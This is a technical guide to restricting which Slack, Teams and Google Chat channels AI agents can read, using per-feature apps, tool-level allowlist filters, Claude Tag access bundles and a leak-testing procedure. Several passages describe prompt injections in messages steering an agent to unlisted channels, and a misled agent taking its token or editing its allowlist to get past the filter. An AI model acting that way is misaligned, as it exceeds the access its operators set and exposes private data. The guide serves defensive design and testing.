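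This makes it harder to limit the incident feature to the channels on its list. If its six channels were in a team with 40 channels, resource-specific consent would give the app access to all 40. The company could move the six to a team of their own, or rely on a tool-level filter to block access to the other 34. Private and shared channels have their own rules for apps, which Microsoft has been changing, so the company should test them separately. It should avoid the *ChannelMessage.Read.All* permission, which lets an app read channel messages across the organisation once an administrator grants it.

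Google Chat calls its conversations spaces. An app that signs in as itself (app authentication) works only in spaces it belongs to, so its access can be limited to a single space. The basic *chat.bot* scope mainly gives the app messages that people direct to it, such as mentions and commands. To list a space's earlier messages as itself, the app needs a further scope and an administrator's approval. Google introduced this option as a preview, so a company should confirm that it is available before planning a feature around it.

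The alternative in Google Chat is to sign in as a user, which gives access to the spaces that person belongs to. An administrator can also use a setting called domain-wide delegation to let a service account act for any user in the organisation. This can expose far more than a Slack user token does, since one credential can act for many people.

| Platform | Smallest unit for reading history | Broader access to avoid |
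|---|---|---|
| Slack | One channel, through bot membership | Search scopes and user tokens |
| Microsoft Teams | One team for ordinary channels, or one chat | *ChannelMessage.Read.All* |
| Google Chat | One space, through app membership | Domain-wide delegation |

Separate apps therefore limit access most precisely in Slack and Google Chat, where the company can choose individual conversations for each app. In Teams, a feature that reads only some of a team's channels needs the tool-level filter from the start.

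## Filter channels in the tools the agent calls

Scopes and channel membership are too coarse to enforce some of the limits the company has recorded, such as the digest's seven-day window. They also can't stop an unwanted invitation from widening what a bot reads. The tool-level filter has to enforce these limits by checking each call before it reaches the platform and each result before it reaches the model.

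The tool needs this check even when the model has instructions to read only certain channels. Those instructions make a wrong call less likely, but hidden text in a message can override them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the model's choice of tool as a proposal that separate code must be able to refuse.

### Where the filter can sit

The simplest place to filter channels is in a custom tool, where the developer writes the check and decides which inputs the model can set. The digest's tool takes no inputs and always returns the past week's messages from the 12 listed channels, so the model can't use it to read other channels.

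The company can also put the check in an MCP server that it runs. Several agents can then share it, and the server can run on a different machine from the agents, which makes it easier to keep the Slack token away from them.

A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and an existing MCP server and forwards only permitted calls. It helps when the company can't change the server, but it has to interpret the arguments and results of every tool it forwards. This is difficult with Slack's official server because its tools are designed to return natural-language responses for models, so a gateway may have to extract channel IDs from running text. LiteLLM's *Slack MCP server*, a guide to using a gateway with Slack's server, also warns that tool names and fields can change without notice. A gateway should therefore reject calls to any tool it doesn't recognise, and it should block search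 if it can't tell which channel each result came from.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a check close to the data is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has less information about the task. A channel allowlist loses little by being enforced close to Slack, because the check requires only the identity of the calling feature and the requested channel.

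### The check, step by step

The same procedure works in all three places.

```
on call (credential, tool, arguments):
    feature = the feature that owns this credential
    if feature is unknown, or tool is not on its tool list:
        log and refuse

    if the tool takes a channel:
        id = channel ID for arguments.channel
        if id is missing, or not on the feature's allowlist:
            log and refuse

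    result = call Slack with the feature's token and fixed limits

    for each item in result, and each item inside an item:
        if its source channel is unknown or not on the allowlist:
            remove it

    log the feature, tool, channel ID and numbers kept and removed
    return what is left, without totals or Slack's page cursor
```

The filter identifies the feature by the credential the agent's program presents. If the model could name the feature in the call, a hidden instruction could make the digest agent identify itself as triage and get triage's channel allowlist.

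The model may refer to a channel by ID, name or link, so the filter converts names and links to IDs before checking the list. It can keep its own table of names for the listed channels, so the app doesn't need permission to look up every channel in the workspace. If a channel isn't on the list, the filter should give the same refusal whether or not the channel exists. Otherwise, an agent could discover private channels by guessing names.

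The filter also sets the fixed limits. For the digest, it sets the start date to seven days ago and ignores any date the model supplies.

A message fetched from a channel's history counts as coming from that channel. Search results and forwarded messages need their own check, and the filter removes anything whose source it can't establish. The filter should also refuse every call if it can't load the allowlist. Some ready-made servers instead permit every channel when nobody has set a list.

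The log is useful for finding faults and attacks, but it can become a second copy of the messages. Slack forbids apps from storing or copying data they retrieve through its Real-time Search API. The log should therefore contain IDs, counts and decisions, but not message text or search terms.

### Reading routes that bypass a history check

Channel history is the easiest to filter because each call names one channel, and the filter checks its ID. But an agent has many other ways to read, and a filter on the history tool alone doesn't cover them.

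| Route | Why a history check misses it | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | A different method fetches the replies | Check the thread's channel ID |
| Incoming events | Slack sends new messages without a tool call | Check the channel before passing the message to the model |
| Search | One call covers many channels | Check every result |
| Files | The agent can request a file by its own ID | Look up where people have shared the file |
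| Canvases | A canvas has its own ID | Permit only canvases the owner has listed |
| Message links | A link can point to any channel | Extract the channel ID and check it |
| Forwarded messages and link previews | Text from another channel appears inside a listed one | Check the source of the embedded text |
| Channel names | Listing channels doesn't open their history | Return only listed channels |
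| Member lists | They contain no messages | Leave the tool out |

The agent's program has to apply the allowlist to incoming events as well as to tool calls. This matters most for triage, which starts when Slack sends the program a new request. If someone adds the triage bot to a private channel about staff performance, Slack starts sending that channel's messages too, and the program could pass them to the model before any tool runs.

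If a file appears in several channels, the filter can permit it when at least one of them is on the allowlist, since that channel's members can already open it there. The filter should remove the names of the other channels from the file's details. Canvases, which are Slack's shared documents, need separate entries because some don't belong to any channel. Slack's own AI settings also have one control for channels and another for canvases and lists.

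It is harder to decide whether to filter forwarded messages. A colleague who forwards a customer's complaint into an incident channel has chosen to show it to that channel's readers, and the summary may be incomplete without it. But an outsider wrote the complaint, and the feature's owner never approved the channel it came from. The filter can remove forwarded text by default and leave a note in its place, and the owner can allow it if too many summaries are incomplete. If someone copies and pastes the text, the filter can't detect that it came from elsewhere.

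Channel names can be confidential too. A channel called "acquisition-northwind" would reveal a planned acquisition to anyone who saw it, and its member list would show who was working on the deal. PolicyLayer's *slack_list_channels*, an entry in a security vendor's catalogue of agent tools, rates a channel-listing tool as low risk because the tool doesn't change anything. That rating is reasonable for public channels that every employee can browse, but not for private channels or for output that guests can read.

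MCP servers can also publish data as resources, which a client can read without calling a tool. *Slack MCP Server*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes a community server, software-engineer-mj/slack-mcp, with a resource that lists every channel's ID, name and size, and whether the channel is private. The filter therefore has to cover resources or turn them off.

### Search

The three example features don't use search, but an agent that answers open questions may need it, and search is the hardest route to filter.

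A developer might start by adding a channel filter to the query. Slack accepts filters inside the query text, with the channel's ID in angle brackets. But the model usually writes the rest of the query, and it may add another channel filter or the word OR, which Slack's search supports. The company would therefore have to test how each combination behaves.

On plans with AI search, Slack can work out filters from ordinary language when a query is phrased as a question, but it warns that the results may vary and recommends writing filters explicitly. Slack also provides a separate field for filters, which it says currently affects only one part of the query, the "term clauses". A developer who put the channel filter there might wrongly think it covered the whole search.

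pkg.go.dev's *slack-explorer-mcp* (2026) describes a community server that closes one of these gaps. It rejects filters typed into the query and takes the channel, user and dates in separate fields. This makes the query easier to control, but the company's own code must still fill in the channel field. If the model does, it can enter any channel.

A filter in the query can also fail without warning, in which case Slack returns results from every channel the token can search. The tool can catch this by checking the channel ID that Slack includes with each message it finds. If the developer has requested surrounding messages, Slack puts them inside the main result, so the tool should remove them when it removes that result.

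Other results take more work to filter. In Slack's sample response, files have no channel ID, so the filter must look up each file or drop it. Channel results include each channel's name, topic and purpose, and anyone who can edit a topic could put a prompt injection there.

The filter should put the allowed channels in the search query to get useful results, and then check the results to enforce the limit. Checking alone can leave very little to return. Suppose the agent may read 6 of the 240 public channels and, though this is unlikely in practice, the matches are spread evenly across all 240. Only 2.5% of the matches would come from allowed channels, or one for every two pages of 20. Slack advises making fewer than ten search calls for each question. Nine pages would yield four or five permitted results, and better ones might be on later pages.

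Result counts can also leak information about channels the agent can't read. If the agent searches for "Northwind" and the filter reports that it removed 17 results, the agent learns that people are discussing Northwind in those channels. By repeating the search with different dates, it could find out roughly when the discussion began. Employees could learn the same thing about public channels by searching themselves, but the count is a leak if the search covers private channels or if guests can see the agent's answer.

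Paging gives a similar clue. Slack returns a cursor, a code for fetching the next page, and leaves it empty when there are no more results. An agent that gets a cursor but no messages can tell that the search found something. It might also be able to write its own cursors, since the sample in Slack's documentation is the text "CURRENT_PAGE:2" in a common encoding. The filter should fetch the pages itself, up to a fixed limit, and return the permitted messages without a total or Slack's cursor. The response time may still vary with the number of pages, but this reveals much less.

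The company can avoid most of these problems by searching only the history of listed channels. Glama's *Slack MCP Server* describes another community server, nikhilchintawar/slack-mcp, that works this way. The server fetches channel history with a bot token and searches it for keywords itself, so it doesn't need a search scope. This method is slow for large channels and misses messages that express the same idea in different words. For an agent that reads a few known channels, it is still safer, because messages from other channels never reach the filter.

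### Keep the token and the list away from the agent

A filter is useful only if the agent has to go through it. If a misled agent can get the Slack token, it can call Slack directly and skip every check. If it can edit the allowlist, it can add a channel and then read that channel through the filter.

Common setup instructions leave the bot token and the list of permitted channels where an agent may be able to reach them. The instructions for nikhilchintawar/slack-mcp, according to Glama, put both in a settings file on the user's computer. A coding agent that can edit its own settings file could read the token and change the list. This may be acceptable for one person experimenting with a test workspace, but not for a company feature.

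The company should run the filter as a separate service, with its own account on its own machine. The service fetches the Slack token from the secrets manager, and the agent's program holds only a credential for the filter. Someone who steals that credential can read the feature's listed channels through the filter, but can't use it to call Slack.

Restricting the token to the filter's IP address adds further protection, and Slack applies the same restriction to its MCP server. The restriction won't help if the agent and the filter share an outgoing IP address, as machines on an office network often do.

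The filter needs permission to read the allowlist but not to change it. The feature's owner can keep the list in a code repository where another person must approve each change, provided the agent can't approve changes there. The program that opens each new incident channel and adds its ID to the list should have its own credential, which the agent can't use.

The company also has to check what else the agent can access. If a user has connected the same agent to Slack's official server, the agent can bypass the filter by reading through that connection. Slack advises caution about using other MCP servers alongside its own because each connected program may gain access to Slack data.

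### Slack's official MCP server has no channel limit

As of October 2026, Slack's documentation for its MCP server describes no setting that limits reading to particular channels. The scopes on its user tokens grant access by type of conversation, not by individual channel. The server's tools cover threads, files, canvases, user profiles and member lists, as well as search and channel history.

If a company granted only the *channels:history* scope, the agent couldn't search or read private channels and direct messages, but it could read all 240 public channels. Signing in with a special account that has joined only six channels wouldn't help, because any full member's token can read public channels the member hasn't joined.

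Slack's other controls limit who can connect and from where. Administrators approve each app and can restrict its IP addresses and review its activity in audit logs. Enterprise+ customers can also manage access to the server in Claude through Okta, an identity service.

Slack says the Enterprise+ setting that blocks its own AI from a channel covers search answers, canvas content and Slackbot's responses. Administrators can also exclude channels from Slack AI in bulk by ID. Slack's descriptions of these two controls don't mention the MCP server or other companies' apps, so a company shouldn't rely on either control to limit its own agent unless it has tested that the control does so. Slack has separate controls for connecting Slackbot to outside MCP servers, which govern what Slackbot can reach outside Slack.

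A ready-made gateway may not limit access by channel. LiteLLM describes access by key or team, a cap on calls and a shared audit trail, but no rule by channel. PolicyLayer offers rules that allow, deny or slow down a tool, or require approval for it. A company could use such a rule to block search, but limiting the history tool to six channels would require a rule that checks the channel ID.

For the three example features, a custom tool with a bot token is simpler than the official server with a gateway. Slack limits the bot to the channels it has joined, and the tool gets structured results it can check.

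### What channel settings in other servers cover

Several community servers have a setting for permitted channels, but its name can be misleading. The table shows how the documentation describes each setting.

| Server | Setting | Posting | History | Search | Listing channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| software-engineer-mj/slack-mcp | `SLACK_MCP_ALLOWED_CHANNELS` | Limited | No limit described | No limit described | No limit described |
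| nikhilchintawar/slack-mcp | `SLACK_CHANNELS` | No posting tool | Limited | Limited | No limit described |
| Slack's official server | None | No limit described | No limit described | No limit described | No limit described |

According to Glama, `SLACK_MCP_ALLOWED_CHANNELS` applies to three tools, which send messages, reply to threads and update messages. An administrator could easily mistake it for the channel allowlist a feature needs, but the agent could still read a channel that isn't on the list and post what it found in one that is. If nobody sets the variable, the server permits posting in every channel.

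`SLACK_CHANNELS` comes much closer. The server checks any channel the agent names in a search or history call, and it limits searches that name no channel to the permitted ones. But the example in its documentation lists channels by name, so renaming a channel could cause trouble. A company using this server should try channel IDs instead and confirm that they work.

Glama's *Slack MCP Server* also describes a third server, which turns posting off by default and can limit it to certain channels. This is a sensible precaution against unwanted messages, but it doesn't limit what the agent can read.

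An older server, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-slack`, has a tool that lists "public or pre-defined channels", according to PolicyLayer. Shortening that list doesn't stop an agent from reading other channels. If a message mentions another channel's ID, the agent can pass that ID to the history tool, and only a check in that tool would block the request.

Channel filters in commercial products also need checking. Glean, a workplace search product, lets administrators list the Slack channels it may use, but two versions of its documentation differ on what the list does. According to one, Glean fetches messages and threads only from listed channels. According to the other, Glean's rules apply only to crawling and indexing, not to how the product fetches data. A company would need to ask Glean which version applies to its setup, then test whether the product can retrieve a message from an unlisted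 channel.

### The levels of least privilege

The five levels of least privilege in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* show which parts of the problem this filter covers.

| Level | What it limits | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the agent can see | Offers only the feature's tools |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Nothing |
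| Argument | The details of the call | Checks the channel ID and sets the dates |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | Removes items from unlisted channels |
| Delegation | The access a sub-agent receives | Applies a shorter list if the sub-agent has its own credential |

The filter operates mostly at the argument and data levels. The paper finds that standard MCP servers using OAuth, the usual system for granting tokens, check the token and its scopes on every request but have no policy on the arguments. A server can therefore confirm that an agent may read public channels without checking whether it should read the particular channel requested.

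The filter does nothing at the invocation level. If a customer's hidden instruction tells the triage agent to read all four support channels when the request concerns only one, the filter permits every call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes research systems that go further, such as AgenTRIM, which narrows the agent's tools at each step. The extra protection may not justify the work for a feature with four channels, but it would be worth more for a general assistant with a long allowlist.

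None of the five levels prevents an agent from combining facts from several permitted channels to work out something that none of them states. For example, three incident channels might each mention a delayed part, and together reveal that one supplier is in trouble. The paper reviews ten families of security mechanism and finds that each offers at most partial protection against this. The company can reduce the risk by keeping its channel lists short and checking who sees the agent's output.

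### Which measure still holds when another fails

The filter and the separate apps overlap on purpose, because either could fail. The table assumes that each feature has its own bot token, no search scopes and a filter outside the agent's environment. If a feature used a user token instead, a faulty filter could expose everything that user can read within the token's scopes.

If someone invites the triage bot to the staff performance channel and the filter also fails, the agent can read that channel. The company should therefore remove the bot from channels it shouldn't be in, even while the filter blocks those channels.

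| Failure | What no longer helps | What still holds | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the bot token | The filter and its allowlist, because the thief calls Slack directly | The app's scopes and channel membership, and any IP address restriction | The full history of the channels the bot has joined, if the thief can use the token |
| The filter has a fault and permits every channel | The allowlist | The app's scopes and channel membership | The full history of the channels the bot has joined |
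| Someone invites the bot to an unlisted channel | Channel membership, for that channel | The filter, which refuses calls and events from it | Nothing new, unless the filter also fails or someone steals the token |
| A hidden instruction asks for an unlisted channel | Instructions to the model | The filter, and channel membership if the bot hasn't joined | The listed channels, and anywhere the agent can send what it reads |

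## Use one shared agent with access set per channel

Separate apps suit jobs that a company can name in advance. A company can instead install one shared agent and attach its tools to the channels where people ask for work. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Tag. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) reported its launch on June 23, 2026, and Anthropic still described it as a public beta that December. A company adds one Slack app, called Claude, and people give it a task by mentioning it in a channel.

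### How access follows the channel

An administrator puts credentials, connected tools, code repositories and instructions in a bundle, then attaches the bundle at one of three levels: all of the company's connected workspaces, one workspace, or one channel. (Anthropic calls these levels scopes, but they are unrelated to Slack's permission scopes.) A channel gets its own bundles plus any attached to its workspace or to all connected workspaces.

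Suppose the company gives the agent access to a ticket tracker in all workspaces, a document store in one workspace and a customer database in one private support channel in that workspace. The agent can use all three in the support channel, but only the tracker and the document store in the workspace's general channel.

These grants add up, so access granted at a narrower level never replaces access granted at a wider one. If the administrator removes the database from the support channel, the agent can still use the tracker and the documents there. Attaching a smaller bundle to a channel doesn't reduce what it inherits, so anything attached at the top has to be safe in every channel below.

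When two bundles have credentials for the same service, the agent uses the credential from the narrowest level, and according to Anthropic it doesn't try the other if that one fails. An administrator could therefore attach a read-only credential to one channel to override a workspace credential that can also write, but there is no such override for repositories.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes one identity shared by all public channels in a workspace and a separate identity for each private channel. Two public channels can still have different tools, because an administrator can attach a bundle to just one of them. Public channels also share the agent's memory. Notes it saves in any public channel are available across the workspace, including in private channels, but notes it saves in a private channel are available only there.

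Pluto Security tested this soon after the launch. It had the agent save a harmless fact in one public channel. A user who had never belonged to that channel then asked about the fact in another public channel, and the agent repeated it word for word. When the firm saved the fact in a private channel, the agent did not reveal it in a public one.

### Anthropic's case for channel access

Anthropic gives two reasons for not having the agent act as the person who asks. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after that person has logged off. And in a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Keeping personal credentials out of the channel also prevents one colleague from using the agent to open another's private documents.

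Basing access on the channel also makes sense for chat because the channel's members will see the agent's answers. A user token reflects what the asker may read, which can be far more than other members are allowed to read. But the agent doesn't determine what the members may read, so the administrator has to do that correctly when attaching a bundle.

Anthropic has since brought back some personal access. By December 2026, the agent could use a person's own connected tools for that person's task in a channel, after asking first. Other people's requests in the same thread still run with the channel's access.

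Anthropic gives conflicting advice on how much access to grant at the start. It reports from its own use that each connected system makes the others more useful, because the agent can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer. It also says that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start and cut back later. But in the same article, it recommends starting with a basic set of tools in a few channels, reading the audit trail and adding one grant at a time.

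The cautious advice is better for deciding what the agent can read. Anthropic sells the product and gives no figures for the benefit of generous access. Cutting back later also depends on someone noticing that the agent has too much access.

### What members can reach through the agent

Anthropic concedes that if a channel's bundle includes a code repository, a member who can't open that repository can ask the agent to read it for them. Anthropic calls this unusual but considers it a necessary step for agents that many people share.

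Anthropic advises setting each channel's access for its least-privileged member. In a private support channel, that might be a trainee who shouldn't see payment records, so the payment system stays out of the bundle. The appropriate access can change whenever someone joins. In most workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so Anthropic warns that attaching a bundle there in effect grants it to everyone, and recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

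Anthropic also plans a check on the person asking. If *C* is what the channel's bundles allow and *U* is what the asker may open, the designs compare as follows:

- an agent with a user token can reach *U*;
- Claude Tag can reach *C*;
- Claude Tag with the planned check could reach only what is in both, *C* ∩ *U*.

Anthropic announced the check in June 2026 for organisations with complex clearance rules, along with one-time approvals for sensitive actions. In December, its documentation still stated that what the agent can do never depends on who asks.

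The check would stop a member from borrowing access, but everyone in the channel could still read the answer. An engineer with access to a repository could ask about it in the channel, and the product manager, who doesn't have access, would see the reply. Preventing that would require the viewer rule again, which checks everyone who can see the channel: *C* ∩ *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ and so on for each member. In a large channel, that could leave the agent with very little it can read.

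### Answering, tools and reading have separate controls

Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* concludes that a customer's security depends almost entirely on configuration. Customers can easily configure the wrong thing because three kinds of control look alike.

| Question | Main controls | What they don't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the agent answer? | On/off switches for all channels, a workspace or a channel | Whether it can find that channel's messages from elsewhere |
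| Which tools does it have there? | Bundles, and tools attached directly | Which Slack messages it can read |
| Which messages can it read? | Channel membership, the search setting and the channel where someone asks | Whether it replies in the channels it reads |

If an administrator switches the agent off in a public channel about a possible acquisition, it will no longer answer there. But by default its search covers every public channel in the workspace, including ones it has never joined, so an employee could ask about the acquisition in another channel and get an answer drawn from the first channel's messages. Making the channel private works better, because workspace search never includes private channels.

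Like any bot, Claude Tag must be a member of a channel to read its full history. For private channels, it also matters where the request is made. When Pluto Security asked the agent to summarise a private channel from outside it, the agent refused both a non-member and a member, even when the request gave the channel's ID. It read the channel normally when someone asked inside it. This is stricter than an ordinary bot token, which can open any private channel its bot has joined, whatever prompted the request.

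The app can be added to more channels without an administrator's involvement. According to Anthropic, any member can invite the app, choose a channel it suggests in a direct message, or approve a message it has drafted for a public channel it hasn't joined. In the last two cases, the app adds itself using the *channels:join* scope. Slack's audit log then shows that the app joined but lists no inviter, so a security team may be unable to tell who was responsible.

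### Run a pilot in chosen channels

The first three steps below are Anthropic's procedure for a pilot. The rest are for limiting what the agent can read and for checking the result. Steps 4 and 5 require an "Owner", the top administrator of the company's Claude account.

1. The administrator opens the Slack page in Claude's settings and turns off "Respond in all channels".
2. On the page of any workspace or channel with its own setting, the administrator selects "Use inherited setting", so that it follows the off position.
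3. The administrator turns on "Enable Claude Tag in this channel" for each pilot channel, and someone invites the app if it isn't there yet.
4. The Owner turns off "Allow direct messages", unless the pilot includes them. The channel switches don't stop direct messages from people who have connected a Claude account.
5. The Owner sets "Channels Claude can search" to "Only channels Claude is in", and checks that no workspace or channel has a wider setting.
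6. Someone types */remove @Claude* in each channel outside the pilot that the app has already joined.
7. A member tests the setup in a new thread, because a running thread keeps the instructions and some of the tools it started with.

It is best to complete step 5 before anyone uses the agent. According to Anthropic, session transcripts keep the search results and messages the agent retrieved, so narrowing the search later doesn't remove what the agent already retrieved.

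If someone invites the app to another channel during the pilot, it answers mentions there with a notice that it is disabled and otherwise stays silent. But it still becomes a member of the channel, and the narrower search setting depends on membership. A public channel added this way therefore probably becomes searchable from the pilot channels, which is why step 6 needs repeating.

Some organisations have a single "Respond in channels" switch instead of separate ones. They can't limit the agent to chosen channels, but they can block it from channels they name.

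### The search limit arrived after launch

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* listed limits on reading among the controls that Claude Tag lacked. The agent could search public channels as any Slack user could. A company could choose where the agent answered and which tools it had, but couldn't turn off this search.

By December, Anthropic had added the setting in step 5. Search still can't be turned off, but an Owner can limit it to channels the agent has joined. By default, it still covers all public channels, and Anthropic suggests that most organisations keep the default, since a narrower search can miss context that people expect the agent to have.

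The most specific setting applies, even when it allows wider access. If an Owner narrows search for a workspace but one channel is still set to "All public channels", anyone asking the agent in that channel can search all of the workspace's public channels (240 in the invented workspace).

Other limits changed too. In July the agent never worked in channels shared with another company, and administrators could not block a channel before someone invited the agent to it. By December administrators could turn it on in shared channels and block channels by name. A company that approved Claude Tag in July because it was always off in shared channels would need to check that the setting that now controls this is still at its default.

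### Guests and other companies

Claude Tag doesn't respond in channels with guests by default. An administrator can change this by choosing "Channel only", which suspends inheritance while a guest is present. The agent then has only the channel's own notes and the tools, repositories and instructions attached directly to that channel. If a guest joins partway through a conversation, the next message from a workspace member restarts the conversation with this narrower access.

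Guests can then question the agent and have it use the channel's remaining tools, but they can't approve its permission requests. They can also ask it to repeat or change the channel's notes. A company should therefore treat those notes, and the channel's instructions, as visible to guests.

Channels shared with another company through Slack Connect follow the same setting, and the agent has at most channel-only access there. The main risk is that bundles an administrator attached before anyone shared the channel still apply once the agent is on, so the other company's employees can use them through the agent. For example, if a support channel has a customer database attached and the company later shares the channel with a supplier, the supplier's staff could query the database. The administrator should remove the bundle before sharing the channel.

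A large organisation may also share a channel among its own workspaces. Anthropic warns against relying on one workspace's or channel's switch, or on a blocked name, to stop the agent for everyone in such a channel. Removing the app from the channel works, but a member can add it back.

### Name patterns can grant or remove access

Administrators can also control Claude Tag by channel name. A blocked pattern such as *\*-confidential-\** stops the agent from reading or responding in matching channels, even if someone invites it. The company should test whether workspace search also excludes those channels. An auto-join pattern such as *inc-\** adds the agent to a public channel when someone creates it with a matching name or renames it to match. If a channel matches both patterns, the block applies.

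A channel rule also attaches a bundle to every matching channel the agent is in, including channels it joined before the rule existed. This makes the renaming risk that Anthropic warns of greater, because a new name can bring credentials. Suppose the *inc-\** rule attaches credentials for production systems. If a member renames a social channel "inc-karaoke", the agent joins it and everyone there can use those credentials through the agent. Renaming can also remove a channel's protection, as when someone shortens "hr-confidential-reviews" to "hr-reviews".

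The blocked list holds at most 50 patterns, so it can't replace an allowlist in a workspace with hundreds of channels unless their names follow a strict convention. Attaching powerful bundles to individual private channels avoids the renaming problem.

### Slack's setting for excluding channels from AI

Slack's Enterprise+ plan has a setting that stops Slack's own AI from using a channel in search answers, canvases and Slackbot's responses. Organisation owners and administrators can use the setting and can let workspace administrators use it too. They select "Restrict AI use" in a channel's settings or in the organisation's list of channels. In March 2026, they could restrict only channels they belonged to, which made it awkward to restrict a private channel with no administrator in it. Slack's instructions from November no longer mention that condition.

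The setting limits reading only, so members can still have Slackbot post a message to a restricted channel. A company that restricts channels in bulk should check the response for a list of any channels Slack couldn't process, because the AI can still read them.

The setting probably doesn't apply to third-party apps such as Claude Tag. In its guide to AI apps, Slack describes apps with agents, including those a company builds itself, as "distinct from native Slack AI features" and tells administrators to control them through app approval. The errors Slack lists for its search method don't include one for a channel excluded from AI.

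To keep data from a search app, Slack tells administrators not to install the app in a workspace whose data it shouldn't reach, and suggests separate apps for secure workspaces. This advice doesn't use the setting either. None of this rules out a hidden filter on the results. A company could test for one by restricting a public channel that contains an unusual phrase and asking the third-party agent to find it.

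### The three features under each design

Claude Tag could do all three jobs in the invented workspace. People would ask for incident summaries in the incident channels. For triage, people would have to mention the agent in each new request, because it replies to other messages only when it judges a reply worthwhile. The digest would run as a routine, a task the agent repeats on a schedule.

In this example, the agent joins only the 20 channels the features need, 16 public and 4 private, and the digest runs in one of its own 12 channels. From a public channel, the agent can reach the other public channels it has joined. From a private support channel, it can reach that channel and the public ones, but not the other three support channels. The table uses the earlier exposure measure, which multiplies each feature's weekly runs by the number of channels a run can reach.

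| Design (invented example) | Incident run | Triage run | Digest run | Weekly exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate apps | 6 | 4 | 12 | 992 |
| Claude Tag, search limited to its channels | 16 | 17 | 16 | 3,896 |
| Claude Tag, default search | 240 | 241 | 240 | 55,640 |

Narrowing the search removes most of the exposure, but the total with Claude Tag is still about four times that of separate apps. The extra channels are all public. A triage run with its own app can reach all four support channels, while one in Claude Tag can reach only the channel where the request arrived. Weekly exposure for the private channels is therefore 800 with separate apps and 200 with Claude Tag.

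Which design exposes less therefore depends on how sensitive the support channels are. If each support channel counts as *w* public channels, separate apps score 192 + 800*w* and Claude Tag with the narrower search scores 3,696 + 200*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is about 6, and Claude Tag has the lower exposure above that. With the default search, Claude Tag has the lower exposure only when *w* exceeds 92.

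The company can bring this advantage to separate apps by using its tool-level filter to confine each triage run to the channel the request came from. This lowers the exposure for separate apps to 392, of which only 200 is in the private channels, and they then do at least as well as Claude Tag at any value of *w*. Someone who stole the triage app's token could still use it to access all four support channels.

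Slack's exclusion setting can't reproduce these read sets. It is a blocklist, so it would need entries for the other 224 public channels. It also applies to every use of Slack's AI, so it couldn't limit the incident summaries to 6 channels and the digest to 12. It is more useful for the four support channels, where it would keep customers' details out of Slackbot's answers. The triage app could probably still read those channels.

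The designs also differ in who enforces the separation. With three apps, Slack keeps the incident app out of the support channels. Claude Tag is one app that has joined all 20 channels, so Anthropic's software has to keep the support channels separate, and the company can't put its own filter between that software and Slack. A fault in Anthropic's software could expose private channels that Slack would have protected from a separate incident app.

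In return, the company has less to build, because Anthropic provides protection that a company building three apps has to match itself with something equivalent. Anthropic keeps the credentials for connected tools outside the environment where the agent runs and blocks traffic to hosts that the settings don't allow. When Pluto Security asked the agent to contact an unlisted host, the network layer blocked the connection and recorded the attempt.

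Claude Tag has looser control over recurring jobs than a separate app does. Pluto Security found that any channel member could create a daily routine with one sentence and no approval, and that other members could change it. A colleague could change the digest's contents without going through Communications, which owns it. With a separate app, that team keeps control of the digest's program and channel list.

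## Test the limits, and what experiments show they stop

Before a feature goes live, the company should try to make it read something it shouldn't. The simplest way is to put a unique, harmless marker in a channel outside the feature's allowlist, then try to retrieve it through every way of reading messages that the filter has to cover.

### Set up the test channels

A good marker is an odd phrase that appears nowhere else in the workspace, such as "copper heron 4172". It shouldn't look like a password or an API key, because a model may refuse to repeat one, and the tester could mistake the refusal for a working limit. The tester should also keep the marker out of every prompt, since the agent could repeat it from there. To test search, the tester puts an ordinary word next to the marker and searches for that word.

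Each feature needs three test channels. One channel left off the allowlist isn't enough, because if the bot hasn't joined it, Slack refuses the read, and even a filter that permits everything would pass the test.

| Test channel | On the allowlist | Bot has joined | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *test-outside* | No | No | Slack refuses, even without the filter |
| *test-joined* | No | Yes | Slack permits the read, and the filter refuses it |
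| *test-listed* | Yes | Yes | The marker comes back |

These channels should be public for the incident and digest apps and private for the triage app, to match the apps' scopes. Each item in a channel, such as a message, thread reply or file, should carry a different marker, so that any leaked marker shows which route the leak took.

### Call the tools first, then ask the agent

The tester calls the tools directly before involving the agent, because a model may never think to use a route that is open.

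1. Call Slack with the feature's bot token and try to read *test-outside*. History should return a *not_in_channel* error for a public channel, or *channel_not_found* for triage's private one, and search should fail because the app has no search scope. The call has to come from the filter's own machine, or Slack may reject it because of its IP address and reveal nothing about membership.
2. Call each of the filter's tools with the feature's credential and ask for *test-joined* by ID, by name and by link. Then post a new message there and check that the program drops the event Slack sends.
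3. Read *test-listed* by each route the feature is meant to use. For the digest, a message from six days ago should come back and one from eight days ago should not.
4. Give the agent an ordinary task. Then ask it outright for the marker in *test-joined*. Finally, post an instruction in *test-listed* that tells it to fetch that marker.
5. Make the permitted history tool return a temporary error, and watch what the agent tries next.

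A simulation may be more practical than a live workspace for running many agent trials. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a simulated Slack with MCP tools that list channels and fetch their history. These tools identify channels by name, so the company still has to test how it handles channel IDs in Slack itself.

The tester should repeat the direct calls and a few of the agent trials after each change below.

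| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Rename *test-listed*, then give its old name to *test-joined* if Slack permits it | The feature can still read the listed channel, and can't read the other under either name |
| Invite the bot to *test-outside* | Slack now permits a direct call, but the filter still refuses |
| Make *test-listed* private (incident and digest apps) | Slack refuses the read because the app lacks *groups:history*, and the owner gets an alert |
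| Replace the bot token | The old token fails, and the new one gives the same results as before |

Each repeat needs a new agent session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses access to its source. An agent that read *test-listed* yesterday may still be able to repeat the marker after losing access, which would look like a leak in the filter.

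### Why the agent's own account proves nothing

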